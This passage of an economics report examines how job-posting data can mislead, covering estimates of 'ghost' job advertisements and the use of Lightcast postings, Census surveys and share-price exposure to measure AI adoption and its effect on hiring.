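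But an employer can fail to fill a job it meant to fill, because it lost the budget or found nobody suitable. At an American Economic Association session, Mueller, Osterwalder and Zweimueller reported that about 20% of closed vacancies in Austria had ended without a hire. If a similar share of searches fail in the United States, and Greenhouse counted every unfilled posting as a ghost, those failed searches would account for a figure like Greenhouse's.

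Ng tried to gauge employers' intentions from what applicants wrote about their interviews. He collected reviews of 1,203 companies from Glassdoor, a site where people describe employers, and kept the 269,347 in English. ChatGPT labelled some of the reviews, and Ng used those labels to train a smaller language model, which classified the rest. He concluded that up to 21% of job advertisements may be ghosts, which he defined as advertisements without an immediate or reasonably foreseeable vacancy. The definition includes standing advertisements for specialists but excludes jobs that are merely slow to fill.

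However, slow hiring is hard to distinguish from ghost hiring in a review. In one review that Ng treats as a sign of a ghost job, the applicant complained of a three-month silence and of interviewers who asked no questions about competence. A badly run search for a real employee could produce the same complaints. The sample also consists of reviews rather than advertisements, and it leaves out ghost postings that never led to an interview. The 21% could therefore be too high or too low, and Ng acknowledges that he cannot verify from his data whether any particular job was a ghost.

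#### The gap between openings and hires

The claim that a third of advertised jobs are ghost jobs comes from subtracting hires from openings. Escalera (2025) did this for MyPerfectResume in *The Ghost Job Economy*, using JOLTS data. Entrepreneur's *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* gives the resulting rate as 28 to 32%, down from as much as 38% in 2021. Fortune makes the same comparison for April 2026, when employers had 7.6 million openings and made 5.1 million hires.

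This method compares openings on one day with hires over a whole month, and it does not examine advertisements. Suppose employers hire 5.1 million people a month, fill every job they open, and take 45 days on average to do it. They would have about 7.6 million openings at the end of any month. The method would count a third of these as ghosts, although all of them end in a hire.

Differences between sectors fit this explanation. BambooHR's *The Phantom Job Market* reports a "ghost" rate of 60% in government and close to 50% in education and health. Government employers would show a 60% gap if they took two and a half months to fill each job. Slower hiring could also account for much of the rise since before the pandemic, when the national gap was under 10%. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, noted in 2024 that hiring was taking longer and that the data did not necessarily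 show more employers advertising without intending to hire.

Sources also disagree about whether ghost jobs inflate JOLTS. Ng argues that they do, because nobody can verify that a job "could" start within 30 days and because placing an advertisement may pass for active recruiting. Senator Gallego (2026) raised the same concern with the BLS and asked how it checks that employers really intend to fill the openings they report. The Congressional Research Service considers JOLTS openings unlikely to be ghost jobs if employers answer honestly. Responses are confidential, so an employer that wants to impress investors or unsettle its staff gains nothing by inventing openings. Confidentiality is a good reason to doubt deliberate inflation, but employers may still disagree about how much effort counts as active recruiting.

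### Hires without a vacancy

Employers fill some jobs without posting them. LMI on the Web's summary of the NLx study attributes the shortage of construction postings to informal hiring, subcontracting, union halls and short assignments. LMI on the Web also describes the opposite problem in software, where an employer may advertise one remote job in dozens of states.

Steven Davis and colleagues found that over 40% of hires were at workplaces with no openings at the end of the previous month. Some of these jobs may have opened and been filled between two JOLTS counts, so the hires did not necessarily all happen without a vacancy.

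Short-lived advertisements are common, at least in technical work. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) found in *Application Flows* that the median posting on Dice.com, a job site for technical occupations, lasted seven days. An advertisement that appears at a random time and lasts a week has less than a one-in-four chance of being live at the end of the month. But a posting's disappearance is weak evidence that the employer has filled the job, because Davis and Samaniego de la Parra found that postings, unlike vacancies, did not last longer when workers were harder to find.

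### Disclosure laws

Lightcast's rules cannot determine whether a posting is for an existing vacancy, but legislators have begun to require employers to disclose this. Ontario has enacted rules, due to take effect in 2026, that will require most employers to do so.

A New York bill would go further by requiring employers to state whether they intend to fill the job within 90 days, intend to fill it later, or only want résumés, and to remove advertisements within two weeks of filling the position, according to SHRM. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to From Day One's *Ghost Jobs Are About to Get Expensive for Employers*. The fine would be $2,500 for each publication or platform, and Korn Ferry's *Scaring Off ‘Ghost Jobs’* adds that it would rise to $5,000 if the employer did not correct the advertisement within 30 days.

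Lightcast could extract such statements, but they would still be the employer's own claims. The Congressional Research Service notes that deception is difficult to prove because an employer's intention is hard to discover and may be subjective.

### When ghost postings distort a trend

As with occupational bias, a constant share of ghosts affects only the level of postings, but a change in the share distorts the trend. Suppose 80 of 100 postings are real, and the ghost share rises from 20 to 25% while the number of real postings stays at 80. The total rises to 107, and an analyst sees 7% growth in demand that did not happen. Ghosts can also hide part of a downturn. If employers instead cut the 80 real postings to 60 but leave the 20 ghost postings up, the total falls by 20% although real demand has fallen by 25%.

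In Revelio's figures, the rise from one posting in five without a hire to one in two means 60% more postings for the same number of hires. That would be a severe distortion if the figures measured only ghost postings. Evidence from Indeed suggests a smaller distortion in recent years. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Internet Has Changed the Way Employers Recruit* (2025) shows that US postings on the site grew by 112% between January 2015 and January 2020, while JOLTS openings grew by 35%. Since the pandemic began, however, the two have moved similarly.

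The spread of online recruiting explains at least some of the earlier gap. In Canada, which collects official data on how employers recruit, the share of vacancies advertised on online job boards rose from 67% in 2015 to 79% in 2024. Since 2020, postings and JOLTS openings have moved similarly, which is hard to reconcile with a rapidly growing share of ghost postings unless employers have also been reporting more ghost jobs to JOLTS.

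Ghost postings can also distort comparisons between groups. Ng found signs of ghost hiring more often at larger firms and in specialised industries, so the number of postings may overstate demand there more than elsewhere. A disclosure law could also change the share of ghost postings in one state on a known date. If New York's bill took effect and employers withdrew their standing advertisements, postings there would fall relative to neighbouring states even if employers hired as many people as before.

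## What the data can and cannot show about AI adoption

Researchers use job postings to study AI in two ways. Some count the postings that mention AI and treat them as a sign that employers have adopted it. Others measure firms' use of AI, or their exposure to it, from another source and use postings to see whether hiring has changed.

### How Lightcast identifies AI postings

Lightcast tags each job posting with the skills named in its text and counts it as an AI posting if at least one of them is on a list of AI skills. As Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* puts it, "Any job that requires one of those skills is an AI job." Lightcast then divides the number of AI postings by the number of all postings. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer and one for a clerk, preferably with ChatGPT experience, each count as one AI posting.

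In 2025, the latest year available, 2.56% of US job postings named at least one AI skill, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Lightcast data. The list of AI skills has over 300 entries in ten clusters, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The largest cluster, "artificial intelligence", appears in 1.70% of all US postings. Machine learning appears in 0.99%, generative AI in 0.41%, AI agents in 0.23%, natural language processing in 0.22% and neural networks in 0.20%. Autonomous driving, image recognition, robotics, and AI ethics and governance each appear in a smaller share. The cluster shares add up to more than 2.56% because one posting can name skills from several clusters.

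PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) also uses Lightcast data but gives 2.8% for the same year. Its figures imply about 1.19 million AI postings, against about 995,000 in the AI Index. The two analyses must differ in their skill lists, their filters or the version of the data they used. A reader who takes one year's share from PwC and the next year's from the AI Index could mistake this difference for a change in demand.

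The list of AI skills keeps changing. Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 AI Index, along with the AI-agent cluster. Its *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, with data up to April 2026, uses a list of over 400. Lightcast recodes old postings, so new labels such as "Generative AI Agents", added in January 2025, do not create a jump in the series. They can still make growth look steeper, because few employers used such terms before they became common. The effect on the total has been modest so far. The whole AI-agent cluster can account for at most 0.23 of the 2.56 percentage points, and for less if many of its postings also name another AI skill.

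Revisions to the counts for existing labels have also been small. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) reported more than 66,000 postings that named generative AI in 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 65,557 for the same year. The count for prompt engineering fell from nearly 6,300 to 6,152.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. On 22 November 2025, Lightcast introduced a new model for tagging skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, and warned users to expect shifts in the tags. The AI Index, which refers readers to Lightcast's notice of these changes, puts Spain at 3.3%, Germany at 1.1% and France at 1.0%. These figures may therefore not be comparable with those in earlier editions. The new model does not affect English-language postings, which make up most of the US data.

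### AI postings as a sign of adoption

The historical model for this approach is *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022), which uses Burning Glass postings from 2010 to 2018. They estimated how many of each establishment's tasks AI could perform, based on the occupations the establishment advertised for at the start of the period. They found that the more exposed establishments began to advertise for AI skills and reduced hiring in non-AI positions. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), cites the reduced hiring as a precedent for its own work. Any effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries was too small to detect in the 2022 study.

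The study also considers how well each establishment's tasks suited AI, and mentions of AI in postings increased most where they suited it best. That pattern would be less likely if firms had mentioned AI only because it was fashionable. But the study covers a period when firms that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists to build it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, firms have been able to subscribe to AI instead.

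Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, uses mentions of generative AI in job postings to measure its adoption, because its use inside firms is hard to observe. He argues that these mentions reflect a firm's official policy rather than employees' private experiments. He asks whether firms that took up remote work in the pandemic adopted generative AI faster. Since well-run firms might do both, he compares firms that faced different pressure from competitors in their local labour markets to offer remote work. A rise of 10 percentage points in the remote share of a firm's postings in 2021–2022 raised the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points.

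Schubert uses the 18 October 2024 vintage of the data, which predates the label "Generative AI Agents". He keeps only full-time jobs, which in Lightcast's coding include postings that do not state their hours. To validate his measure, he compared it with what executives told investors in earnings calls and found that the two matched closely across industries. This is useful support, but a firm that wants to look modern may mention AI to both investors and applicants.

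#### Adoption without advertising

Firms can adopt AI by buying software or training the staff they already have. In March 2026, the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms how much they spent on AI, including software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and IT support. A firm could spend heavily on all of these without advertising a job.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, observed this kind of adoption directly in the account records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. Within adopting firms, people across job functions and levels of seniority actively used it, and early-career workers used it especially intensively. Most of these people do not need to be AI specialists. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not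 formally adopted it.

#### Building AI and using it

Many terms on the skill list, such as neural networks and machine learning, describe the work of people who build AI systems. A marketing assistant who drafts copy with a chatbot needs none of these skills. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that adopters most often reported using AI in sales and marketing (52%), ahead of strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

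Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, found that in Europe basic data skills were necessary for AI adoption, while specialised skills such as machine learning strengthened it. A list of specialised skills will therefore miss some adopters that have only the basic ones.

The list also picks up jobs that do not involve building AI. Python, the main programming language for AI, appears in 258,674 of the AI Index's AI postings, or about 26%. Some of the rest must be for technical jobs that do not mention Python, but the low figure suggests that many are for people who will use AI or work alongside it. The total share of AI postings therefore includes both building and using AI, and researchers interested in only one of them need a narrower list. Borri and colleagues wrote such a list for AI use, with phrases such as "AI tools" and "AI-assisted".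 Only 2.3% of the postings in their sample of publicly listed companies matched it.

#### Boilerplate and fashion

If a company ends every job advertisement with a sentence about its leadership in AI, its postings for receptionists may count as AI postings. Lightcast interprets new AI skills in postings as evidence of "real, strategic investments", but finding an AI term in a posting does not show whether the job involves AI or the company is only promoting itself.

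The risk is greatest for general terms. The "artificial intelligence" cluster of terms first overtook the machine learning cluster in 2024, and about two-thirds of AI postings now contain a term from it. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, about 6% of firms had adopted AI by late 2025, judging by their job postings on Indeed. AI keywords appeared in an average of 41% of those firms' postings, up from 25% in 2018. The increase could mean that AI has spread to more jobs within the firms, or that more firms have added AI to the standard text of their postings. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the term appears in the duties and requirements or in the company description.

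#### Skills that employers take for granted

Once a skill becomes common, employers may stop asking for it, and AI postings could then fall while use rises. This concern is reasonable, but Lightcast's figures for ChatGPT, chatbots and conversational AI do not yet show it happening. Lightcast reports that the three terms "all saw a decrease" from 2024 to 2025, but only their shares within the AI-agent group fell. Postings that named ChatGPT rose from 5,535 to 14,376, and the counts for the other two terms also rose. The shares fell because the group as a whole grew about fourfold.

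### Comparison with surveys of AI use

The main official measure of AI use by US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents two changes to the survey's wording. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

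The first change had a large effect. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The share jumped to 17.3% almost as soon as the wording changed. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the survey, shows a rise to 24.6% by early October 2026. After the switch to "Super Intelligence", the share was 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name has made little visible difference.

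Other surveys give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of workers in a household survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
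| Stanford HAI, from Lightcast data | US postings that name an AI skill | 2025 | 2.56% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | US firms judged to be adopters from their advertisements | Late 2025 | About 6% |
| Census survey, old wording | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Census survey, broader wording | US firms using AI in any function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Census survey, newest wording | US firms using AI in any function | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
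| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | As above, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Allen | US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published 2026 | 69% |

Part of the gap between 2.56% and the Census figures arises because the Census counts firms, not postings. Its survey counts a firm that uses AI as an adopter even if none of the firm's advertisements mentions AI. In Indeed's data, 6% of firms name AI in 41% of their postings. If these firms advertise as much as others, about 2.5% of all postings name AI. Counting firms instead of postings more than doubles the figure, but 6% is only about a third of the Census rate for late 2025.

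Weighting firms by employment widens the gap between the survey and the postings. Large firms use AI more often and also place more job advertisements, so the survey's employment-weighted figure of 32% is a fairer comparison for postings than the unweighted 18% for the same months. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from firms that buy AI tools or whose current staff use them, because the survey asks about the whole business while postings cover only the jobs a firm is trying to fill.

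The job-posting and Census data agree better on which sectors use AI most. Information, professional services and finance have the largest shares of AI postings, at 13.2%, 6.5% and 5.3%. In the Census data, AI use reaches 50 to 60% among very large firms in the same three sectors.

Growth was also similar in 2025. The Census rate rose by 68% in the year to September, according to Allen, and PwC's count of AI postings rose by 66% between 2024 and 2025. The match is partly luck, because the Census rate is a share of firms, while PwC's figure is a count of postings, which would have risen when Lightcast added new sources in June 2025. Measured growth also depends on the choice of cluster. Mentions of generative AI rose eightfold, from 0.05% of US postings in 2023 to 0.41% in 2025, while the Census rate on its old wording less than tripled between September 2023 and late 2025. Those mentions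 would therefore have greatly overstated the speed of adoption.

The survey has its own errors, as the jump in November 2025 shows, but firms' stated plans have been consistent with their later behaviour. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### The effect of the mix of jobs

Hershbein and Kahn found that computer jobs are heavily over-represented in postings. These jobs are also the most likely to mention AI, so the raw share of postings that mention AI is higher than it would be if postings matched the mix of jobs in the economy.

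In a hypothetical example, computer jobs make up 12% of postings but only 3% of jobs. AI appears in 20% of postings for computer jobs and 0.5% of other postings. The raw share of postings that mention AI is (12% × 20%) + (88% × 0.5%), or 2.84%. Weighting by jobs, as in the OECD's approach, lowers it to (3% × 20%) + (97% × 0.5%), or about 1.1%. The table shows how two different changes affect each measure.

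| Invented case | Raw share | Share weighted by jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Computer jobs fall from 12% to 9% of postings | 2.26% | 1.09% |
| AI mentions outside computing double to 1% | 3.28% | 1.57% |

In the second case, the raw share falls by a fifth even though no employer has changed its demand for AI skills within any occupation. In the third, AI spreads quickly through the rest of the economy, but the raw share rises by only 15%, while the weighted share rises by 45%. Raw shares are therefore a poor way to detect the spread of AI beyond the technology industry.

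Researchers can avoid much of the distortion from uneven coverage of occupations by following trends within each occupation. If the share of accounting advertisements that mention AI rises from 1% to 2%, that change does not depend on how many programming advertisements the dataset contains. This approach also removes the need for weights. But it requires accurate occupation codes, and it cannot show whether accounting firms have only added AI to their boilerplate or have bought AI software for the accountants they already employ.

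### Postings as the outcome

The limits of AI skill lists matter much less when researchers measure AI use from another source and use job-posting data only to count postings. Borri and colleagues did this in November 2026 to study AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by calling other software. They took weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models, and measured growth in the amount of text that models processed when they called outside tools. They estimated how closely each listed US company's share price moved with that growth, after accounting for movements in the overall market. A company has high exposure if its shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use grows quickly.

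To link exposure to hiring, they matched employer names in Lightcast to listed companies. They standardised the names, accepted a match automatically if the industry codes agreed and reviewed the rest by hand. Where the names differed, they used company reports and a database of subsidiaries to find links. They fixed the set of employers matched to each company at the end of 2024, so that later additions would not be counted as growth in postings.

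Borri and colleagues linked 5,558 Lightcast employers to 3,370 listed companies. To exclude companies that Lightcast covered poorly, they kept only those that averaged at least eight postings a month in 2024. This left 1,784 companies with 34.8 million postings, about 18% of the US total from January 2022 to July 2026. The minimum makes sense because a company that goes from one posting to two appears to double its hiring. But the results do not cover small or private employers, or listed companies that rarely advertise.

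Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine months. Borri and colleagues also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, on 29 September 2025. Companies whose exposure before the release was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in the six months after it. Also controlling for exposure to AI in general reduced the estimate to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company.

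The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. About 11% of postings had senior titles, so the non-senior group also includes most mid-career jobs, and the decline may not have fallen only on beginners. Seniority is also hard to identify from an advertisement. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), another study based on Lightcast data, notes that Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only when its text is clear, and the study treats the rest as intermediate.

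#### Other causes of a fall in hiring

Companies post fewer jobs for many reasons, including weak sales and high interest rates. Borri and colleagues controlled for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics, and found no significant link between exposure and postings in the months before the release. The estimate within occupations was 3.28%, so a different mix of jobs does not explain the whole result. Lightcast expanded its sources in June 2025, but this is unlikely to explain the result either, because the comparison starts from average postings in July to September.

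These checks make a link with AI agents more plausible, but they do not show that the companies had replaced workers with agents. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, not whether companies were using agents. Companies with higher exposure were more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, but only by 1.39 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. Anything else that affected the same companies from October 2025 could also have produced the pattern.

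Liu and Webber found no such pattern when they measured adoption with the Census survey, but both results can be right. Borri and colleagues also found no significant link with general AI exposure once they controlled for exposure to agents, and the Census question does not separate agents from other uses. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in a supplement to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and 2.0% reported a decrease. A company can advertise 4% fewer jobs for half a year with very little effect on the size of its workforce, so postings may show a change in hiring well before employment figures do. They may also reflect a change in advertising that never affects employment.
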